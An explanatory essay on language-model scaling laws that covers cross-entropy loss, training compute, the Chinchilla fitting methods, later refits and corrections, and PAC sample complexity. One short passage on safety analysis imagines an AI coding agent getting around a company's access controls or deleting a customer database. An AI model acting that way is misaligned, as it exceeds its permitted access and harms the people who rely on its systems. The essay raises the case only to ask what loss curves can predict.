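# Scaling laws for language models: what they show about sample complexity, and what they cannot predict about generalisation

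## Loss, scaling laws and the meanings of "generalisation"

A scaling law for language models is a fitted formula that estimates a model's average prediction error from its size, the amount of text it was trained on, or the computation used in training. Companies use these formulas to plan large training runs, which cost too much to repeat. People also use them in arguments about safety, where they want to know what a system will be like before it exists. Whether the formulas help with that depends on exactly what the error measures.

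### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program draws one of the candidates at random according to their probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again.

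The pieces are tokens, which are often whole words but can be smaller. A typical tokeniser (the program that does the splitting) keeps common words whole and breaks up rare ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, gives the example of "Leiden is beautiful in summer.", which is split into seven tokens, including "Lei", "den" and the full stop.

Inside the model sit its parameters, millions to trillions of adjustable numbers that turn the input text into probabilities. During training, an algorithm runs the model over existing text, compares its probabilities with the token that really came next, and nudges every parameter so that this token would have been slightly more probable. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to what actually came next, take the natural logarithm, and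 flip the sign. Suppose the text continues "the old harbour":

| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Loss (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| old | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| harbour | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The average is 1.46 nats, the unit used when the logarithm is natural. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.46 ≈ 4.3, which means the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to an even choice among 4.3 options. (Some papers call the loss "log-perplexity".) Lower is better for both. For comparison, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a model that gave each token equal probability would have a loss of 10.8 nats.

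Two models with different tokenisers split the same text into different tokens, so their losses per token are not directly comparable. Readers can easily forget this when they compare losses from different papers.

The loss matters because a model has to learn a lot to lower it. Jurafsky and Martin give the examples "The square root of 4 is", where good prediction takes arithmetic, and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", where it takes literary history. They also list "The professor said that", after which a model may learn to expect "he". Learning any of these lowers the loss, because the loss measures fit to the text, including the parts nobody would want a model to imitate.

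### Training compute

Three quantities describe the scale of a training run: the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D) and the training compute (C). Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs (operations on numbers in the format computers use for decimals).

C follows from the other two, roughly. Kaplan and colleagues count it like this. When the model turns text into probabilities, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, another 4N. That is 6N per token, and over the whole run

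C ≈ 6ND.

The approximation leaves out some arithmetic, including the part that depends on how much preceding text the model looks back at. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOPs. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) puts the real figure at 5.76 × 10²³. The approximation therefore misses about an eighth of the total, which hardly matters on plots that span many powers of ten.

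Regulators use the same quantity. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI set a threshold of 10²³ FLOPs, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A model above it counts as general-purpose if it can generate text, images or video and is not limited to a narrow task. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes a worked example from the guidelines with 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens and 7.5 × 10²² FLOPs, a compute figure that equals 6ND to within rounding.

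### Power laws

A quantity y follows a power law in x when y = a·x^k for some constants a and k. The area of a square is a power law in its side, with k = 2. For a loss that shrinks with scale, k is negative. Multiplying x by ten always multiplies y by the same factor, 10^k, no matter where on the curve one starts. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y = log a + k · log x,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope k. So researchers plot these things with logarithmic scales on both axes, look for a straight line, and extend it.

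A learning curve plots a learner's error against the number of training examples. Theorists had been deriving power laws for such curves since at least the early 1990s, well before large language models, mostly with exponents of −0.5 or −1. They were studying sample complexity, roughly how many examples a learner needs. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured the curves in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They shuffled each dataset, cut it into portions that roughly doubled in size, searched for the best model at each size, and scored all of them on the same held-out data. The work took about 50 years of processor time.

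They found straight lines in all four fields, but no existing theory accounted for the slopes. The exponents were mostly between −0.07 and −0.35. For models that predict words, the exponent was −0.066, which means that halving the loss takes about 39,000 times as much data. With an exponent of −0.5, it would take four times as much. A better network design lowered the line without changing its slope, and two quite different designs for predicting words had almost exactly the same exponent.

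Kaplan and colleagues then extended the work of Hestness and colleagues, which had mainly covered data, to model size and compute. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Given enough data, the loss fell as N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the model's size reduced the loss by about 5%. The network's proportions barely mattered. A model could be far wider and shallower than another of the same size, and their losses would still be within a few percent of each other.

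The word "law" overstates how firmly this establishes a *power law* rather than some other curve that looks straight over the measured range. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of the field, rates the power law as no more than a good candidate, because the studies tended to fit it without using statistical tests or trying rival formulas. There is also no agreed explanation for why cross-entropy falls this way, which *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still lists as an open question.

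### The floor

No straight line of this kind can go on forever, because text is not fully predictable. After "My sister was born in the month of", a reader who knows everything about English still has to guess. Even a perfect predictor would therefore have some loss, equal to the entropy of the text. Hestness and colleagues drew the full learning curve in three parts: a flat start where the model has too little data to do better than guessing, a straight middle, and a flat end where only irreducible error remains. They did not reach the flat end in any of their real applications.

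Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it either, and fitted their formulas without a floor, though they noted that one must exist. Hoffmann and colleagues added a constant E to theirs, the irreducible loss, and let the power laws describe only what lies above it, the excess loss. This sounds like bookkeeping, but it changes what the slope means. Take an invented case with a floor of 1.7 nats and an excess loss that falls with the exponent −0.3:

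| Data (relative) | Excess loss | Total loss | Apparent exponent of the total since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.70 | |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.20 | −0.089 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.95 | −0.052 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 1.83 | −0.029 |

Progress seems to slow down in a plot of total loss, but subtracting the floor of 1.7 first gives a steady line for the same models. Exponents from fits with a floor therefore measure something different from exponents from fits without one. Nobody can measure the floor directly, so it has to be estimated in the same fit, and any error in it becomes an error in the slope.

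### Three things that "generalisation" can mean

All these losses are measured on text that the model did not train on, so people say that scaling laws describe how well models generalise. That is true in one sense of "generalise", but the word has at least two others, and most of the confusion in this area comes from switching between senses.

A model could be trained on the archive of a forum where gamblers describe their bets and other members say whether each bet was wise.

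Researchers can test in-distribution generalisation, which is performance on new data from the same source, by holding back one post in a hundred and measuring the loss on those posts. This is the kind of generalisation that scaling laws normally measure. The main risk is contamination, where test posts slip into the training data and make the loss on them too low. When a model sees each piece of text only once, researchers hardly need a separate test, because each batch is new to the model when it arrives. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore used the smoothed training loss as an unbiased estimate of the test loss.

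Generalisation under shift would mean predicting text such as a chapter from a statistics textbook, which also discusses odds and bets, but in different prose and for different reasons. Kaplan and colleagues trained models only on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, then measured the loss on books, Wikipedia and a general crawl of the web. The loss on these other sources was somewhat higher, and it fell in parallel with the loss on the original source as models grew. How long a model had trained made no difference beyond its effect on the original loss. This is good evidence that the curves carry over at least to other ordinary prose, which is a fairly mild shift.

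Then suppose that, by luck, every bet in the archive with good odds won and every bet with bad odds lost. Judging bets by their odds would fit the members' verdicts as well as judging them by their results. If a user describes a bet with excellent odds that lost and asks whether it was wise, the training data do not settle the answer, a problem called underspecification. Two models with identical loss on the archive could answer in opposite ways.

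Researchers have run a similar test, called "hindsight neglect". Van Duijn and colleagues describe the version by McKenzie and colleagues (2023), who put the ambiguous examples in the model's input instead of its training data. Every example showed a bet whose result matched its odds, but the final question showed a bet whose result did not. Small models answered at about the level of chance. From around 10²² FLOPs of training compute, the models of the time did worse than chance. More compute normally lowers the loss, so models that were better at predicting text gave worse answers on this test. Presumably they had become good enough to infer a rule from the examples, and the rule they inferred was to judge a bet by its result.

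The standard remedy is to test a model on the kind of language it will be used for. In an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) advise, for example, testing a model on chemistry lectures if it will transcribe chemistry lectures. This works when somebody can collect the lectures, but nobody can collect a representative sample in advance for a general assistant that millions of people will use in ways its makers have not thought of.

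### What a safety analysis has to predict

To judge whether an AI coding agent with access to a company's servers is safe, we need to know what it can do (such as find a way around the access controls), what it will do (use that way around, or report it), and how often it fails badly (deletes the customer database once in a thousand jobs, or once in a billion). How much of this can we learn from a loss curve?

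Test loss clearly has some connection to what a model can do, since models with lower loss have generally been more capable. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish the weak claim that test loss falls as a power of compute from the strong claim that new abilities emerge as it falls. They consider the weak claim testable but uninteresting in itself, and the strong claim untestable unless its defenders name the abilities in advance. "Uninteresting" seems harsh for a formula that engineers use to size their models, but the complaint is fair for safety purposes, because the worry is about what models can do rather than their test loss.

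The curves above describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. What the model will do also depends on post-training, which the curves do not cover. In this second stage, before releasing the model, developers train it further on examples of instructions with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score from human raters or an automatic checker.

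Rare failures are hard to see in the loss because it is an average over tokens. If two models make the same predictions except on one token in a million, where the worse model gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 22,000 and the better one gives it a probability near 1, their losses differ by 10 nats on that token but by only 0.00001 nats on average. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that retraining the same model from a different random start changes its loss by about 0.02 nats, two thousand times as much.

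## How the Chinchilla law was measured and what it says

A company with a set number of processors for a set number of weeks has a fixed compute budget C. Since C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the company can use this budget to train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. The split with the lowest loss is called compute-optimal, and the Chinchilla paper by Hoffmann and colleagues is mainly an attempt to find it.

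At the time, developers followed Kaplan and colleagues, who had concluded that most of any extra compute should go into a larger model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, but all three trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to check this advice and concluded that existing large models were much too big for their compute. To test this, they trained a smaller model, Chinchilla, with about as much compute as Gopher.

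### Three ways to find the best split

The test models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens of web pages, books, news and code.

The disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues is partly about the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it from zero during a short warmup and then lower it along a cosine curve. Hoffmann and colleagues found that this decay should end at about the same time as the run. When the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run, the model finished with a clearly higher loss, so they matched the length of each schedule to its run.

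In what could be called the envelope method, Hoffmann et al. trained models of several fixed sizes four times each, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest. For each run, they plotted loss against the compute spent so far. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded the model's parameter count, N, and the number of tokens it had been trained on, D. They then fitted power laws to describe how N and D grow with compute.

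For its isoFLOP ("equal FLOPs") method, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" used nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. At each budget, it trained models of many sizes, giving larger models fewer tokens to keep total compute the same. Plotted against model size, the losses at each budget form a U-shaped curve, because the models at one end are too small and those at the other have seen too little text. The paper fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the best model size for that budget. It then fitted a power law to the nine best sizes as a function of compute.

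In the direct fit, they fitted a single formula to the final losses of all these runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for having finite data. A standard decomposition of error from learning theory motivates these three terms. An optimiser fitted the five constants by minimising the Huber loss between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. The Huber loss grows more slowly than squared error for large misses, so a few odd runs cannot dominate the fit.

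The methods gave these exponents, with 10th to 90th percentiles in brackets:

| Method | N grows as C to the power | D grows as C to the power | For 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 0.50 (0.488–0.502) | 0.50 (0.501–0.512) | 3.2 × model, 3.2 × data |
| IsoFLOP | 0.49 (0.462–0.534) | 0.51 (0.483–0.529) | 3.1 × model, 3.2 × data |
| Direct fit | 0.46 (0.454–0.455) | 0.54 (0.542–0.543) | 2.9 × model, 3.5 × data |
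| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.5 × model, 1.8 × data |

So model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. The isoFLOP method gave nearly the same result on two other datasets, with a size exponent of 0.50 on C4 (filtered web text) and 0.53 on GitHub code. The largest isoFLOP compute budget was about 190 times smaller than Gopher's, so any advice about models trained with that much compute is an extrapolation.

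### Deriving the best split from the formula

The direct fit has the advantage that the best split follows from it by calculus. Put D = C/(6N) into the formula, so that only N is left to choose:

L = E + A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β.

As N grows, the model term falls and the data term rises. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel, which is where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA/N^(α+1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0.

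Multiply by N and put D back in:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

This has a simple meaning. At the best split, a model 1% larger would lower the loss by as much as 1% more text. Solving for N and D gives

N_opt = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The optimal number of parameters grows as compute to the power β/(α + β), where β is the exponent of the data term, not the parameter term. If β is smaller than α, the data term shrinks more slowly, so tokens have to grow faster than parameters to keep the two terms in balance. If α = β, both grow as the square root of compute, and the number of tokens per parameter stays the same at every scale.

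With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues found, the formula gives an optimal model for Gopher's compute budget of 40 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, or 60 tokens per parameter. Their envelope method gives 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens, or about 22 tokens per parameter. By all three of their methods, Gopher was far too large for its budget. The cause of the difference between the two estimates was identified two years later.

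### Why Kaplan and colleagues got a different answer

Kaplan and colleagues had also trained transformers on web text, but they got an exponent of 0.73 instead of 0.50. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for nearly all their runs, with the decay spread over about 130 billion tokens. To estimate a model's loss after 10 billion tokens, they used its loss at that point in the longer run, when the learning rate had barely started to fall. A run with its own 10-billion-token schedule would have reached a lower loss, so their method overstated the loss of short runs. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed out that many of the earlier models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of their own had over 500 million, and that the trend bends slightly as models grow.

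The explanation about schedules is plausible, but two groups tested it in 2024 and found that it accounts for little of the gap.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy between the two laws to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. A language model starts with an embedding table, which turns each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left this table out of N because the trends looked cleaner without it. By Pearce and Song's formula, the table makes up half of a model that has 10 million other parameters, but under 5% of one that has a billion. The larger model is therefore 100 times the size of the smaller one without the table, but only 52 times with it. Leaving the table out exaggerates the growth in size among small models, which makes the size exponent too high.

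To check that this was enough, Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from the Chinchilla formula for models of the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had used. Fitting a power law without counting the embeddings gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, even though the formula implies about 0.5. They also trained five models with at most 5 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings and 0.74 without. Matching the schedule to several run lengths, as Hoffmann and colleagues had done, only raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas their explanation requires it to fall.

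Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, took the more laborious route. They imitated the original set-up on two datasets of web text and corrected one thing at a time, in over 900 training runs. Each row of this table keeps the corrections above it, except that the last row drops the decay again:

| Correction | Size exponent, OpenWebText2 | Size exponent, RefinedWeb |
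|---|---|---|
| None (imitation of Kaplan and colleagues) | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the output layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The output layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. The warmup lasted 1.6 billion tokens for models of every size, but the smallest models should ideally have finished training before it ended. This made the small models appear to need more text than they did, so the amount of text needed seemed to grow only slowly with compute. The tuning in the last row mostly concerns the batch size, which is the amount of text used for each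 update. Kaplan and colleagues used half a million tokens per update, which left small models with only a few hundred updates.

In the last row, the exponent reaches 0.50 with a learning rate that never decays, which settles the question about schedules. Decay lowers the loss, and Porian and colleagues found that it helps more as compute grows, but it has little effect on the best split of compute between model size and data.

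The table starts near 0.86 rather than the published 0.73 because the raw measurement of Kaplan and colleagues was 0.88. They had noticed the batch-size problem and corrected for it by calculation to get 0.73. When Porian and colleagues tuned the optimiser but restored the old warmup and counting method, they got 0.72. The two explanations therefore agree that counting mattered most, but disagree about whether the warmup contributed. Porian and colleagues worked at roughly the scale of the original study, with models of up to 901 million parameters, so their estimate of how much each factor contributed is probably the better one.

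All these flaws shrink as models grow, so they would have mattered little in a study of large models. But Kaplan and colleagues had enough compute only for small ones, and developers then used the resulting slope to choose the size of models a hundred times larger.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and comparing it with DeepMind's own Gopher, which had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the tokens. The compute was about equal. (6ND makes Chinchilla's a sixth larger, but it undercounts Gopher's.)

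Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost every test. It predicted the text better in every part of the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, court opinions and chat logs. On Wikipedia articles its perplexity was lower, at 7.16 against 7.75. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Forecasters had expected the best model of June 2023, more than a year later, to reach 63.4%. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another broad collection of tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla also needed much less compute to run, because the compute needed to produce text depends on the size of the model and not on how long it trained.

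The comparison has several weaknesses. Chinchilla saw over four times as much text, so it had more chances to see test material during training. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench. Chinchilla also used a better optimiser and a slightly different tokeniser, and stored its parameters more precisely. In a separate trial with a 680-million-parameter model, the new optimiser and the extra precision lowered the loss on their own. Some of Chinchilla's lead must come from these changes, but the paper does not measure how much. Hoffmann and colleagues also had only these two large runs to compare, with none at intermediate scales.

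Toxicity was an exception to the general pattern. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher, but an automatic classifier found about the same level of toxic language in 25,000 samples from each model, with mean scores of 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher.

### The refit

Many people wanted to use the five fitted constants for their own calculations. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tried to reproduce them. Without the original data, they recovered 245 of the runs from a graph in the paper, using the position of each dot for size and compute and its colour for the loss. They set aside five runs with extremely little text for their size and fitted the same formula to the other 240. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, report quite different constants:

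| Constant | Original (unrounded) | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| Size exponent β/(α+β) | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

They found two mistakes, one of which was rounding. The paper prints β as 0.28, and the fuller value, 0.2849, appears only in comments in the paper's source file. The missing 0.0049 matters because β is the exponent of a very large number, the number of training tokens D. With 100 billion tokens, D^0.0049 is about 1.13, so using the printed value makes the data term about 13% too large. This accounts for most of the poor fit between the printed formula and the recovered data.

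The other mistake was in the fitting. Hoffmann and colleagues used an optimiser that stops when further steps bring too little improvement. They averaged the penalty over the runs instead of summing it, which made every improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the optimiser stopped before it reached the best values. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this.

An optimiser fitting this formula is especially likely to stop too early. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each constant affects the quality of the fit, and found that changing A or B barely affects it, even with perfect data. An optimiser can therefore get the exponents nearly right and stop because the fit is hardly improving, while A and B are still well off. The paper recommends searching only over α and β and solving exactly for E, A and B at each step, which is possible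 because the formula is linear in those three constants.

The early stop also explains why the direct fit reported a strangely narrow range for the size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated this range by refitting random subsets of their runs, but each refit stopped almost where it started, so the results hardly varied. Besiroglu and colleagues got a range about 50 times as wide. Since uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, they calculated that the published range would have required about 600,000 runs.

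The refit also removes the disagreement between the methods. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the original constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter. The unrounded constants give 59 at Chinchilla's compute and reach 70 at about seven times that compute. The refit gives about 20, in line with the envelope and isoFLOP methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. The paper is now usually summarised as "twenty tokens per parameter", although developers often train on far more.

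### Errors that would change the answer

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper do not match the model designs listed beside them. The printed counts differ from those given by the standard formula for a transformer's size for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at worst. They refitted the law with the printed counts, with the standard formula, and with an adjusted formula that reproduces 44 of the 50 printed values. The constants hardly changed, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 training tokens per parameter.

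They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. If every count is wrong by the same factor, the fit absorbs the error into the coefficient A. The recommended ratio of tokens to parameters shifts, but it still stays constant as compute grows. Random errors mostly make the estimates less certain. Errors do more damage when they change the counts of small and large models by different proportions. Adding the same number of parameters to every model, or subtracting it, moved α between 0.20 and 0.48, and the recommended ratio then rose or fell steadily with compute.

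Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that practitioners can rely on the Chinchilla results. That seems right for errors of the size they found. But the harmful kind of error does happen in practice, since Kaplan and colleagues made a similar one when they left embeddings out of their parameter counts. The tests by Schaeffer and colleagues also change only the parameter counts, not the measured losses or the formula.

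The isoFLOP method also has a weakness, because it fits a symmetrical parabola to a valley that is lopsided unless α = β. When Czech and colleagues applied the method to noise-free losses generated from the published Chinchilla formula, its recommended number of tokens for a much larger run was wrong, though by at most about 5%. The errors are much larger when the tested sizes sit mostly on one side of the valley's lowest point. In the published data for Meta's Llama 3, they found that the method recommends about 60% more tokens than a direct fit does, which they estimate would waste 6.5% of the compute of the largest Llama 3 model, worth about $1.4 million. For Chinchilla's own data, the method's recommendation would waste 38% of the compute budget by the standard of a direct fit, or 12.5% after they removed the poorly placed runs.

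The formula could be wrong too. It adds a model term to a data term, so the benefit of more text is the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on a public set of 404 training runs and found that it fails across the whole range. Increasing size and data together lowers the loss by more than the two separate gains added up. Kaplan and colleagues had used a formula that links the two, and Videau and colleagues restore the link with one extra constant, k:

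L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. On runs larger than any used in the fit, the extra constant reduced the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% of the loss in one set of experiments, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% in another. The Chinchilla formula is least accurate when a model has far too much or far too little text for its size. The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded had far too little, with under 0.4 tokens per parameter.

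The best split can still be derived the same way, because raising the bracket to a power does not move its lowest point. But the constants inside the bracket change, and so does the recommended ratio. Videau and colleagues calculate that the two formulas' recommendations differ by a factor of 100 at the compute of today's largest models. The largest model in their data has 25 billion parameters, and the largest they trained themselves has 10.8 billion, so the factor of 100 is better evidence of how much two good fits can differ beyond the data than of which ratio is right.

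### What each fit predicts for the two models

The table shows how much the choice between the two sets of constants changes the formula's results for Chinchilla (N = 70 billion, D = 1.4 trillion) and Gopher (N = 280 billion, D = 300 billion). The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| | Chinchilla, refit | Gopher, refit | Chinchilla, original | Gopher, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
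| Floor E | 1.817 | 1.817 | 1.693 | 1.693 |
| Model term A/N^α | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| Data term B/D^β | 0.075 | 0.132 | 0.142 | 0.221 |
| Predicted loss | 1.974 | 2.000 | 1.921 | 1.967 |

Both fits predict a lower loss for Chinchilla than for Gopher. In both, Gopher's larger size lowers its loss by about 0.03 nats, but its smaller training set raises it by more than that. Chinchilla's slightly larger compute budget does not explain the difference. If Gopher had trained on another 50 billion tokens to make 6ND equal, the refit would still predict a loss of 1.992, higher than Chinchilla's.

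The size of the improvement is less certain, at 0.026 nats under the refit and 0.046 under the original constants. The difference looks more serious when expressed as compute. A model with the best split could have matched Gopher's loss with half of Gopher's compute according to the refit, or a third according to the original constants.

The two fits also give different optimal model sizes for Chinchilla's compute budget. The optimum is 73 billion parameters under the refit, almost exactly the size DeepMind built, and 41 billion under the original constants. If the refit is correct, a 41-billion-parameter model trained on the same budget would have a loss only 0.003 nats above the minimum, equivalent to wasting about 11% of the compute. A developer can therefore miss the optimal size by nearly a factor of two with little effect on loss. The optimal size is also hard to measure, because models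 slightly larger or smaller have almost the same loss.

The gap between the refit and the original constants grows with scale. At 10²⁶ FLOPs, the refit gives an optimum of about 16 tokens per parameter and a model of a trillion parameters, while the original constants give about 93 tokens per parameter and a model less than half that size. Even within the refit, Besiroglu and colleagues consider anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at that scale consistent with the data. The evidence still supports the rough conclusions that parameters and tokens should grow at similar rates and that the models of 2021 were trained on far too little text.

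The estimate of the loss floor is not robust. It was 1.69 in the original fit and 1.82 in the refit, a difference of four standard errors. When Besiroglu and colleagues restored the five excluded runs, it rose to 1.89, and the data exponent β rose from 0.37 to 0.45. They report a best ratio of 25.6 tokens per parameter for this fit, but their printed constants give about 6 at Chinchilla's compute, so it is hard to tell how much the ratio depends on those five runs. When Schaeffer and colleagues added to or subtracted from the parameter counts, the estimated floor ranged from 1.57 to 1.90.

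This is because a change in the floor, E, can be offset by a change in the data term, B/D^β. For an infinitely large model, the predicted loss is E + B/D^β. At 10 billion tokens, the original constants give 2.275 and the refit gives 2.276, although B differs by a factor of five. The predictions are 1.85 and 1.90 at a trillion tokens, and 1.74 and 1.83 at 100 trillion. Far from the floor, a high E with a data term that falls quickly gives nearly the same losses as a low E with one that falls slowly. Chinchilla's excess loss above the floor, which is the most that further scaling could remove, is therefore 0.23 nats under the original fit and 0.16 under the refit.

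## Sample complexity and what the data exponent measures

The data term of the Chinchilla formula, B/D^β, is the part of the loss that more training text would remove. Solving it for D gives the amount of text needed to reach a chosen loss. But the fitted term only describes a particular set of training runs, so β does not measure the sample complexity of language, which is a guarantee about how much data is enough.

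### How learning theory counts examples

Suppose a lift won't move above some weight limit, and a learner has to work out the limit from a log of past loads and whether the lift moved for each. The possible limits form a class of rules, and the loads come from some unknown distribution.

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) defines sample complexity as the smallest number of examples, m(ε, δ), with which some learning algorithm succeeds for every distribution and every true rule in the class. The algorithm succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it produces a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where δ corresponds to "probably" and ε to "approximately".

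The lift's learner can guess that the limit is the lightest load the lift refused. It is then wrong only about loads between the true limit and that guess. Its error exceeds ε only if all m trips missed the band just above the limit that holds a share ε of all trips. The chance of this is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Setting e^(−εm) equal to δ gives

m = ln(1/δ)/ε,

or about 300 trips for an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. The argument never uses which loads are common, so it holds for every distribution.

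If the lift has a faulty sensor and sometimes refuses a light load, no limit fits the log perfectly any more, and the learner has to compare how often each limit is wrong. A proportion estimated from m trips has a standard error of at most 0.5/√m, which is five percentage points after 100 trips and half a point after 10,000. The learner therefore needs on the order of 1/ε² trips to tell apart two limits whose error rates differ by ε.

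Both rates hold in general, but they also depend on the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For the lift, d = 1, since no weight limit lets a heavy load through and stops a lighter one. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) gives the rates, up to constant factors, as (d + log(1/δ))/ε when some rule in the class labels all the data correctly, and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² when the distribution is arbitrary. In the arbitrary case, ε is the excess over the error of the best rule in the class. If d is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every distribution.

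If we solve these rates for the error, it falls as 1/m or 1/√m, which is the source of the exponents 1 and 0.5 in older work on learning curves.

### Three parts of the loss

In an appendix, Hoffmann and colleagues justify their formula by splitting the loss in a similar way. Let f* be the best predictor that could exist, f_N the best transformer with N parameters, and f̄ the model that training actually produces. Then

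L(f̄) = L(f*) + [L(f_N) − L(f*)] + [L(f̄) − L(f_N)].

L(f*) is the entropy of the text, which becomes the floor E. L(f_N) − L(f*) is the cost of using a transformer of limited size, which becomes A/N^α. L(f̄) − L(f_N) is the cost of training on only D tokens and seeing each of them once, which becomes B/D^β. It corresponds to ε in the case of the faulty lift, because both are an excess over the best member of a class. ("Once" is approximate. The final Chinchilla run went over Wikipedia 3.4 times and over its main web collection 1.24 times.)

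This last part combines two errors, which can be separated using another transformer, f̂, the one of size N that fits the D training tokens best. Hoffmann and colleagues note that they never obtain f̂, because they stop after a single pass through the text. Bottou and Bousquet make the same separation in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. The estimation error, L(f̂) − L(f_N), arises because a finite sample represents the source imperfectly. The optimisation error, L(f̄) − L(f̂), arises because training stops before it finds the best fit. The optimisation error can be negative, since a large model that fitted its training text perfectly might predict new text worse than one that stopped early.

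In single-pass training, every batch brings both new text and another update, so the loss curve cannot separate their effects. Both affect the loss. When Hoffmann and colleagues switched to a better optimiser, the loss fell without any additional text. The data exponent β therefore reflects both the text and the training method.

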